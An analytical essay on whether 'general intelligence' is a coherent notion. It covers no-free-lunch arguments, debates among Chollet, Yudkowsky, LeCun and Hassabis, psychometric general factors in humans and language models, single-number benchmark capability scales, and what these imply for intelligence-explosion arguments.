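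They proved that some algorithm has an average error below one half when the average uses weights that favour simple functions, much like the weights that define AIXI. They called this result "extremely weak". The algorithm in their proof does little more than guess 1 when every example so far has been 1, and its advantage over chance may be small.

A learner that prefers simple rules can also be misled by unrepresentative examples. Suppose it must report the first digit of a four-digit binary number, and it sees the answers only for 0000 to 0111. All eight answers are 0, so the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining numbers. If the learner saw the answers for a random half of the numbers instead, it would very probably find the right rule.

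Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, likewise conclude that the theorem's practical importance depends on what real learning problems are like and how well a learner's built-in preferences match them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* contains a second no-free-lunch result, which limits what experience can teach a learner about which problems to expect. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, the problems a learner has already solved carry no information about the next one.

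Evolution can't avoid this problem either. The paper describes an infinite population of creatures, each born with a random function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those whose output equals the input survive. The creatures left after three days have been right every time, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance. Selection produces useful instincts only if the first creatures already tended to have simple functions, as they might if simple molecular machines form more often than complicated ones.

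This is the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century and which logic alone doesn't solve. But it is a problem for critics of general intelligence too. Anyone who refuses to assume that the world has patterns has to give up physics and biology as well as AGI, including all the evidence that brains are limited. Some researchers try to describe these patterns. Poggio Lab, at MIT, attributes the learnability of the world to *sparse compositionality*, roughly the idea that complicated functions break down into simpler ones that each depend on only a few variables.

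### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's coins

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, two years before he published his own measure of intelligence, Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He said this follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, by which "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He argued that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, it makes sense only with respect to a specific problem.

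He thought the evidence also supported this view. The AI systems of the time specialized in tasks such as playing Go or sorting images into 10,000 categories, while octopuses specialize in being octopuses and humans in being human. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth that can suck and eyes on a moving head. He concluded that nobody could make an agent arbitrarily intelligent by tuning only its brain, any more than a factory could raise its output by speeding up only the conveyor belt.

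The theorem shows only that a method has to favour some problems over others, and the favoured problems can form an enormous class. Narrowing that class to "a specific problem" takes another argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this objection at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to limit AI was "not a promising sign". Then he worked through a simple case, predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased. Suppose that at the start every possible bias is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, *Laplace's rule of succession* puts the probability of heads on the next flip at

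$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

This is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. The no-free-lunch assumption instead makes every *sequence* of flips equally likely. Someone who starts from it and sees a thousand heads in a row still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next flip.

A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is a specialist. No rule does better on a coin with exactly that bias, but it does badly on most other coins. The cost of being a generalist can be worked out in bits. A rule that gave probability p to what actually happened pays a penalty of −log₂ p, so guessing 50% costs one bit per flip. Over 1,000 flips, the penalties are:

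| Rule | 730 heads | 70 heads | 500 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% | 841 | 1,789 | 1,172 |
| Laplace's rule | 846 | 372 | 1,005 |

Laplace's rule does only 5 bits worse than the specialist on the specialist's own coin, and more than 1,400 bits better on the coin that rarely lands heads. With a fair coin there is nothing to learn, and trying to learn loses about 5 bits. Yudkowsky said that this may not be a free lunch, but "it's not all that expensive".

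He then ordered four predictors by generality. The fixed 73% guess suits one coin, while Laplace's rule suits any coin with a constant bias. A human can also see that HTTHTTHTT repeats, while Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-in-three chance of heads. Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal that weights every program by its simplicity, is the most general. It would eventually predict any sequence generated by a program much shorter than the data it has seen, and in a world without patterns it would do only slightly worse than guessing 50%.

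As Yudkowsky says, the order holds for the kinds of environments the real world tends to produce. In our universe, a coin that has landed heads a million times in a row is more likely to land heads again than tails. Evolution had not prepared people for the Moon, but they could walk on it because induction still works there. In a universe where an electron's charge had no relation to its last measured value, humans would fail too.

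This is a good answer to the theorem. It takes "more general" to mean "does well across more of the problems that a patterned world produces", which is compatible with equal averages over all logically possible problems. But Yudkowsky picked four predictors that are easy to rank, since each can handle nearly everything the previous one can. It may not be possible to rank two minds this way if each is better at different things.

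Yudkowsky was less concerned about the octopus. The brain's motor cortex might be like the fixed 73% guess and never adapt to eight arms, or it might be like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which starts at 73% but can learn a different ratio from another thousand flips. Either way, he expected people at a console to learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes. Chollet is right that a general learner needs some experience of each new situation, but Yudkowsky asked why it would matter if an AI needed three days of it. The theorem doesn't determine whether it would need three days or thirty years, a difference that greatly affects how fast an intelligence explosion could go.

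The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, though not with its title. His response doesn't mention the theorem. He thought focusing on "intelligence" was unhelpful, since an algorithm could already beat most people on IQ tests and one with an IQ of 300 would surely follow. But he granted that a simulated population of *average* humans, if it were larger and faster than the real one, would speed up scientific discovery. That argument works whether or not human intelligence is general, because the simulated people need only the abilities people already have.

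### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument came back in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. People think of themselves as general, he said, "but it's simply an illusion". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers his remarks and the reply they drew. Currin (2024), in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, reports an earlier lecture in which he said he hated the term AGI because humans are "highly specialized".

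LeCun's case rests partly on counting the possible visual tasks. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, the brain can receive 2^1,000,000 patterns from one eye. A visual task such as spotting a cat sorts those patterns into "yes" and "no", and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them. A brain can represent only a tiny fraction of those ways.

Every physical system fails this argument's test. A machine that takes N bits to describe is one of at most 2^N machines, so machines of that size can together compute at most 2^N different functions. N would need more than 300,000 digits to cover all the visual tasks. The fraction of tasks a system can perform is practically zero for an insect, a person and a superintelligence, so it can't show that people are unusually specialized. Almost all the missing functions are also patternless, and Lattimore and Hutter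 consider learning them no more interesting than predicting random coin flips.

LeCun's examples are more convincing. One is a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information still arrives, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other children. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, and they depend on signals from neighbouring points in the world arriving side by side. Another example is chess, which he said people "suck" at because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Both tasks are full of patterns, yet the unaided brain handles them badly.

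Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialize somewhat in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he took generality to mean what an architecture could learn in principle. He described brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". On chess, he was more impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747.

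Hassabis is right that general intelligence differs from universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as a score for success, while he is talking about a capacity to learn. But generality "in the Turing Machine sense" is less than anyone wants from an intelligent system. An old laptop with unlimited memory could run any program, but it isn't generally intelligent, because it has no way of finding the right program in a reasonable time.

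His point about invention is stronger. People can't play chess like a machine, but they wrote the programs that do. The child with the scrambled nerve might never see well, but engineers with a computer could probably work out the fibres' original order by checking which ones tend to fire together. Human abilities look much broader when one includes deliberate reasoning and tools, not only the brain's built-in circuits.

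### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the case for specialization in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that humans look general only because generality is defined by what humans can do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, who is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not hard to write a program that beats him easily. They reject Hassabis's reply, with which Elon Musk had agreed. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, and argue that even if they are, real brains have finite memory, time and attention.

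They think AGI is a bad goal for the field because its definitions are infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because it covers every computable environment. They consider Chollet's inconsistent because he admits that human cognition is general only "in a limited sense". They say that assessing OpenAI's standard, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, would require an ever-growing list of tests.

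They propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI) instead. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress by how quickly it learns something new.

Their main argument for specialization combines the no-free-lunch theorem with the premise that energy is limited. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so it will lose to a system that concentrates on a few.

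That follows only if the generalist divides its energy evenly. It could spend half on the most important task, a quarter on the next and so on, and never run out. Legg and Hutter's weights are similarly uneven. The argument also assumes that effort spent on one task is wasted on the others, but learning arithmetic helps with both physics and accounting. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share structure.

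The no-free-lunch theorems apply to SAI as much as to AGI, because no system adapts faster than any other when averaged over all possible tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the tasks to those that humans can do or that "have utility", but they don't define utility. A defender of AGI can limit the tasks in the same way. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "general" and partly about engineering, since Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best results from collections of specialized modules rather than one uniform system.

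The change of name makes little difference to the singularity argument. Humans can design AI systems, so an SAI could by definition learn to do it better than they can, which is the first step in Good's argument. A narrow specialist that was superhuman only at AI research could also take that step. The theorem doesn't address whether the process would then speed up.

### What does a generalist give up?

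The theorem rules out a method that beats all others over every logically possible problem. It does not determine how far a generalist falls behind specialists on real-world problems. That gap depends on whether the scarce resource is data or computing power.

When data are scarce and computing power is unlimited, the mathematics favours the generalist. Suppose a predictor combines 1,024 specialists, giving them equal weight at first and then shifting weight towards those that predict well. On any data, its total penalty is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits more than that of the best specialist. That difference is negligible over a million predictions, but it could be fatal if the first ten are the ones that matter. Yudkowsky makes a similar exception for cases where survival depends on the first few coin flips.

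*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* extends this to a universal predictor with access to everything its designers can consult, such as the whole internet. A specialist can beat this generalist by at most the number of bits of information about the data that its code contains and the designers' sources lack, plus a fixed constant. A specialist that wins by 50 bits must therefore contain roughly 50 bits of such information, which no short program can create from nothing.

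But the guarantee assumes unlimited computation. Running 1,024 specialists at once takes about 1,024 times as much computing as running one, and nobody can run a universal predictor at all. The paper leaves the trade-off between data and computing time to other work. Goldfeder and colleagues make their best case here, pointing out that even simple kinds of planning become intractable in the worst case, and that an agent can often avoid this by restricting itself to a narrow class of environments.

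The experimental evidence is more limited, and it is mixed. Goldfeder and colleagues cite *negative transfer*, in which training one network on conflicting tasks makes it worse at them. They also note that some large models send each query to a specialized subset of their parameters. This routing is evidence for specialization, but within a system that is general as a whole.

Their main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed to predict protein structures and which set a new standard of accuracy in 2021. They find it "plausible" that a system would be worse at this task if it also had to fold laundry. AlphaFold shows how good a specialist can be, but they don't compare it with a generalist that had the same data and computing power.

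In computer vision, however, neural networks that assumed only a little about images greatly outperformed earlier systems built on hand-designed features, and have since been largely replaced by networks that assume even less. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this history but think it concerns *knowledge* of a domain rather than *focus* on one. They expect that future engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but that the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

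In one of the few direct measurements, a digit-prediction test by Zenil and colleagues, every language model fell further behind a basic statistical code than an ideal generalist could. Those models were fairly small and the sequences were artificial, so the result is weak evidence about how well the best current systems do useful work. But it shows that breadth can reduce a trained model's performance far more than the theory requires.

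The course of an intelligence explosion would depend partly on how many extra resources generality requires. If it requires few, a system that becomes much better at designing AI will probably become better at many other things as well. If it requires many, AI-design ability could improve quickly while ability in medicine or diplomacy improved only when people or machines devoted resources to building a specialist system for it.

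## Can minds be ranked on a single scale?

If a machine's skill at designing AI can improve much faster than its skill at medicine or diplomacy, "more intelligent" may not describe a single quantity that can keep increasing. When two systems are each better at different things, ranking them requires deciding which things matter more. Critics conclude that minds can't be ranked on a single scale. Defenders reply that abilities rise and fall together closely enough for "more intelligent" to be a useful description. Researchers have measured how closely abilities vary together, so evidence can settle part of this dispute.

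### Ladders and betterness

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly compares ranking minds by intelligence to the old idea of ranking species by how evolved they are. Every living species has billions of years of successful reproduction behind it, so a bacterium is as highly evolved as a person. He thinks nobody could put a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence either, because no single measure covers them all. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless and that AI will produce minds that are "extra-human" instead of superhuman.

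His conclusion is broader than his examples support. Even if nobody can rank a squirrel against a dolphin, some other pairs of minds might be easy to rank.

Robin Hanson made a related point in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), a parody about someone who discovers the basics of a grand theory of "betterness". This person uses the theory to get better at health, work and making money, and also at improving the theory. After a few rounds, they are good enough at everything to take over the world. Nobody worries about this, because "better" only sums up many separate improvements. Hanson thinks people use "intelligent" in much the same way. An intelligent person or company has many useful abilities, and making either broadly smarter means improving a wide range of them, which is usually slow. He allows one exception for someone whose mind has been dulled by a drug, since stopping the drug can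 restore many abilities at once. Otherwise, he thinks theories that improve many different abilities are rare, and he wants some sign that one exists for intelligence before he takes the fear of an intelligence explosion seriously.

Hanson's objection is harder to answer than Kelly's because it concerns what causes intelligence. Even if everyone agreed on how to score intelligence, it might be like a country's standard of living, which economists can measure but governments can raise only by improving roads, schools and hospitals one at a time.

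### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give the fullest recent case against a single scale. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do but deny that it can be reduced to one number. Suppose someone sorts all mental work into types, gives each type a weight, tests a system on every type and calculates an overall intelligence of 3.56. Someone else could choose equally plausible weights and get a very different result. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem when it weights environments.

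They also object to treating the human level as a fixed point on the scale. The standard shifts; for example, people regarded chess as a peak of intellect until machines mastered it. It also favours what our species happens to do well, since people learn languages easily but find abstract logic hard. They think calling a self-driving car unintelligent because it fails at a chess tournament is about as unfair as a dolphin blaming people for their poor skills in the sea.

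Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have *strange intelligence*, a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities unlike any person's. For example, an image classifier can mislabel a picture after a change that no person would notice. They argue that such errors don't prove that these programs understand nothing, as some critics claimed, because people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Likewise, they argue that a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine is broadly capable, because performance on IQ puzzles correlates with wider abilities, at best, only in humans.

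They apply this to the singularity argument. A graph of an intelligence explosion plots intelligence against time. If nobody can rank minds, intelligence can't be plotted on the vertical axis, so "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially".

They are right, and even ranking minds in order would not be enough, because the claim that intelligence doubles every year requires a scale on which "twice as much" has a meaning. Other quantities could still grow exponentially, such as the number of AI systems, their speed or the amount of research they finish each month.

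### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks this kind of objection requires too much of an ordinary word. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he describes concepts as "bundles of useful correlations". Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping things. These contests would nearly always have the same winner, so one word can stand for all of them. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, if one is better at boxing and the other at lifting, but people keep using the word. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, though there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

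This defence depends on measured correlations. Alexander accepts that if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights, people could fairly drop the word "strength". For intelligence, he cites a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores always rise together in exact proportion, and 0 that neither helps to predict the other.) The correlation between the strength of a person's two hands is similar, at 0.76.

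Alexander then describes a "strength explosion". Someone puts steroids in a box with a very tight lid, and anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger still. He thinks the invention of writing did something similar for human thought. The example is a good answer to the charge that an intelligence explosion makes no sense, and Alexander says he is not trying to show that one will happen. But the box works only once, and a second rise in strength would need another box with a lid that the new strength was just enough to open.

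The comparison with strength is also flawed because physical abilities that go together in people can be separate in machines. A person's arms and legs are strong together because they share one body, with the same age, hormones and exercise habits. A crane can lift far more than Tyson but can't punch. Kelly observes that two centuries of industry have not produced one machine that beats an average person at every physical task. Only evidence about AI systems can show whether their abilities are correlated as an athlete's are.

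### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. A *general factor*, or *g*, is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of this correlation. Researchers often look for it with *principal component analysis*, whose first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarizes findings that this component typically captures 40–60% of the variation, that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95, and that *g* predicts education, job performance and health.

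The correlations are well established, but psychologists disagree about what causes them. Spearman proposed a "mental energy" that all thinking draws on, and later writers suggested the speed of mental processing or a particular network in the brain. If one of these explanations is right, enhancing a single factor would improve every ability.

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that test scores correlate because each test draws on many small processes and different tests use some of the same ones. If the mind contained 1,000 independent processes and each test used a random half of them, any two tests would share about 250 of their 500 processes, and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component would capture 55% of the variation, which is well inside the human range, even though the mind in this example has no general ability.

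Van der Maas and colleagues proposed *mutualism* in 2006, the idea that separate abilities reinforce one another as a child develops. Reading teaches a child things that help with mathematics, and mathematics exercises reasoning that helps with reading. Suppose a child's ability in each subject settles at her talent for that subject plus half of her ability in the other. A child with a talent of 6 for mathematics and 3 for reading ends up with abilities of 10 and 8. If the two talents vary equally and are uncorrelated across children, the abilities still correlate at 0.8.

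These theories can fit the same test scores but predict different effects from improving one part of the mind. Mutualism contains a feedback loop, but that isn't enough to support the singularity argument, because the gains can shrink with each round. In the example, an extra point of talent for mathematics raises reading by half a point, which raises mathematics by another quarter of a point, and the total gain in mathematics never exceeds one and a third points. Whether such a loop leads to runaway growth depends on how strongly each ability improves the others, and correlations between test scores aren't enough on their own to determine that.

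### Other animals

Krakauer notes that there is also evidence for a general factor in mice. But a factor like this compares mice only with other mice, so, like an IQ score, it can't rank a mouse against an octopus. To compare species, researchers have to give them the same tasks, and the choice of tasks can decide which species ranks higher.

Alexander thinks minds can be roughly ranked. He ranks humans above chimpanzees, followed by cows and then frogs, and he attributes this order mostly to the number of neurons each has, citing the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. He makes an exception for specialized instincts such as a bird's sense of direction. Chilson and Schwitzgebel emphasize that many species excel at the few tasks their way of life rewards and do badly at others, so they expect skills to correlate poorly across species.

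Both views may be partly right, because there could be a clear order among a frog, a cow and a chimpanzee even if there is none among a parrot, a squirrel and a dolphin. But Alexander's exception for instincts excludes many of the skills that would contradict his ranking, perhaps including the squirrel's memory for acorns.

### The general factor in language models

AI language models are easier to compare than animals because they can all take the same tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts how early studies disagreed. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in a much larger sample. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests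 that cover most human abilities, and machines may need a different set.

More recent studies also find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems. Krakauer used five, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The research group Epoch AI analysed a larger and more varied collection of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025).

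| Who took the tests | Tests | Variation captured by the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| People, typical result | Many different sets | 40–60% |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| 156 models (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*) | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| The same 19 models, allowing for release date | 5 benchmarks | 77% |
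| Models with at least eight scores (Epoch AI) | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |

These percentages do not show that models are more "general" than people. The first component usually explains more of the variance in a few similar tests than in many varied ones, and it would explain 20% even if five tests were completely unrelated. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores.

Release dates explain some of the correlation. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so any two tests will correlate across a sample that spans several years, just as height correlates with vocabulary across a primary school. Krakauer allowed for this by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. All ten correlations between the five tests stayed positive, and the first component still captured 77% of the variation. Some models are therefore better at all five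 tests than others of the same age.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been weakening. On four of the tests, the first component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after that, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. He concludes that AI is moving towards a "society of minds" instead of AGI. But the three periods contain only eight, seven and four models, and a general factor explains less of the variation when the models are all about equally good. When Krakauer added models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component never captured less than 90% of the variation on the same four tests.

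Krakauer also found that seven of the ten correlations between the five tests became negative after he subtracted the general factor. Most of this follows from the arithmetic and is not evidence of hidden trade-offs. When five tests have almost equal weights in the general factor, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so a model above average on one remainder has to be below average on at least one other. This produces an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer found −0.24.

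The correlations that remain after accounting for the general factor may be more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a general factor, with some task-specific correlations left over.

### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a single scale for AI models. Benchmarks wear out quickly as scores approach 100%, and many pairs of models have never taken the same test. Ho and colleagues wanted to join the benchmarks together so that such models could still be compared. Their equation for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

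$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. They fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

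OpenAI's GPT-4 got a capability of 1.60 and its GPT-5 got 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the equation gives GPT-4 a score of about 17% and GPT-5 a score of about 93%.

The equation fits quite well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The capability numbers also account for 85% of the variation in how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time people need for it. But Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on the image test. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, and they chose it because it was the simplest approach to try.

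The equation assumes that models can be ranked on a single scale. As long as the slopes are positive, a model with a higher C gets a higher predicted score on every benchmark. If models couldn't be ranked this way, the only sign would be a poor fit. The ranking also depends on which benchmarks the researchers include. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and they point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

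The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test. If they added 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the predictions would stay the same. GPT-5's number is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the published scale but would be only 9% higher on the shifted one, so neither percentage is meaningful. Differences between numbers can still be compared, because OpenAI's o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 wherever the zero is.

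This partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Researchers do have a measure to put on the vertical axis for existing language models, and the best models have risen on it by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI publishes a version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the scale alone doesn't show whether progress is exponential, because the same trend is linear in capability units and exponential in the length of tasks that models can complete, which grows roughly 7.6-fold a year. Choosing between a measure and its logarithm requires a separate argument.

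### Jagged abilities

A strong general factor may seem to conflict with the jagged mixture of strengths and weaknesses that Genewein and colleagues expect, but a set of models can have both. The scores in this table are invented:

| | Mathematics | Judging research proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 45 |
| Model B | 70 | 50 |
| Model C | 95 | 55 |
| Human expert | 60 | 77 |

Across the three models, the two columns correlate at more than 0.99, so a single factor would account for nearly all the variation. Yet Model C is much better than the expert at mathematics and much worse at judging proposals. Factor analysis usually rescales the tests so that their scores have the same spread. The 55-point rise in mathematics then counts the same as the 10-point rise in judgement, so an ability that hardly improves can still correlate perfectly with the general factor.

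Research judgement is a real example, and it matters for an intelligence explosion because somebody has to choose which experiments to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could identify which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. A Claude model wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence.

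Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The models matched them about 41% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only the best model, Claude Fable 5, beat chance, and it did so narrowly. With little time to reason, it scored 48%.

Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Their preferences shifted when the two proposals swapped places. Despite instructions not to, they also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

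The human standard is not very reliable either. Before the discussions and filtering, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. A model would also lose marks for preferring a proposal because of a merit the researchers had missed. TASTE therefore shows that models don't share these experts' taste, but it doesn't show whose choices would lead to better research.

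*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four research areas with the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models wrote the proposals after reading each area's literature up to the end of 2025. They were better at finding the directions that people worked on than at turning them into concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals lower, especially for expected success. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst, which makes it less likely that the models had spotted good opportunities that people overlooked.

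Other results from 2026 are equally uneven. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as able to solve extremely hard problems but very poor at working out what the user wanted. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the profile he describes is the kind that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect.

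### What the correlations leave open

A general factor among existing models doesn't show that their abilities have a single cause. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves the model at everything. In its alternative, the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could also make their scores rise together.

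The contingent world is close to Hanson's view of intelligence as a summary of many abilities. AI development gives better evidence about this view than correlations do, because it shows what happens when someone changes one thing. Alexander relies on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that attempts to program human understanding into AI do worse than adding more computing power and training data. Models trained only to predict the next word of web text overtook specialized programs at many language tasks. In 2011 Hanson thought such broad improvements were rare, so he was probably too pessimistic.

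Some evidence also supports the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on models that write software and act as agents, and those models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI found this pattern as a weak second factor in its analysis, which it called "Claudiness" and considers only slight evidence. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if every improvement in one area improved performance in all the others, though training for one industry may turn out to help with others.

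In a deep world, a system that found a better training method would make its successor better at almost everything. In a contingent world, every skill would need its own data and training. AI systems could do that work too, so an intelligence explosion would still be possible, but each generation would take more effort.

The correlations also can't show that the general factor continues beyond the tested range, because they come from models built by similar methods and tested on tasks that people could write and mark. Taller schoolchildren tend to run faster, but that doesn't mean a person four metres tall would outrun Olympic sprinters. Ho and colleagues already think they may have overestimated how hard the newest benchmarks are, at the top of their scale, because few models had done well on them.

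### Better at nearly everything

The singularity argument doesn't need a complete ranking of minds. If system A is at least as good as system B at every task and better at some, A ranks higher whatever weights people choose, provided that every task has some weight. The arbitrary weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to affect which one ranks higher only when each system is better at something, as with a squirrel and a person.

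Requiring one mind to beat another at every task is too strict a test for ranking them, since humans don't beat chimpanzees at everything. Requiring it to be better at nearly every task is almost as useful. Suppose mind A scores 20 points higher than mind B on most tasks and 50 points lower on a few exceptions. A still has the higher weighted average unless the exceptions carry at least two-sevenths of the total weight. People can therefore disagree widely about the weights and still agree that A ranks higher.

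Defenders of the argument could therefore claim that each generation of machines will be better than the last at nearly every task involved in building AI, instead of claiming that it will be "more intelligent." Language models' record so far supports a claim of this kind, at least for the tasks that benchmarks cover. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept it, since they expect machines to become extremely proficient across a wide range of tasks while remaining worse than people at some.

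The weaker claim gives the direction of the improvements but not their size, so it can't show that they will be large or that they will speed up. The exceptions may also matter more than their share of an average suggests, because research tasks depend on one another and poor performance on one can hold up the rest. A machine might write code and prove theorems better than any person but choose experiments little better than chance, and so waste much of its work. People could choose the experiments instead, but the pace of research would then be limited by how quickly they could choose.

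## Is the human level a ceiling, a threshold or just a point?

The singularity argument requires that intelligence can rise above the human level, and how far it can rise depends on where human ability comes from. Chollet attributes most of that ability to culture, bodies and institutions, so he expects little from a better brain on its own. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people crossed a threshold long ago and can already understand anything that any mind could. Yudkowsky thinks all human minds are close together on a long scale of intelligence, and he sees no reason for machines to stop near them.

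The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects to giving the human level a special status in singularity arguments. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he places human intelligence on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and doubts that progress would suddenly speed up when a machine passed the human level. Some defenders of these arguments answer that people are special because only they can design new forms of intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes the conclusion, since people may not be intelligent enough to design a machine that could start an intelligence explosion.

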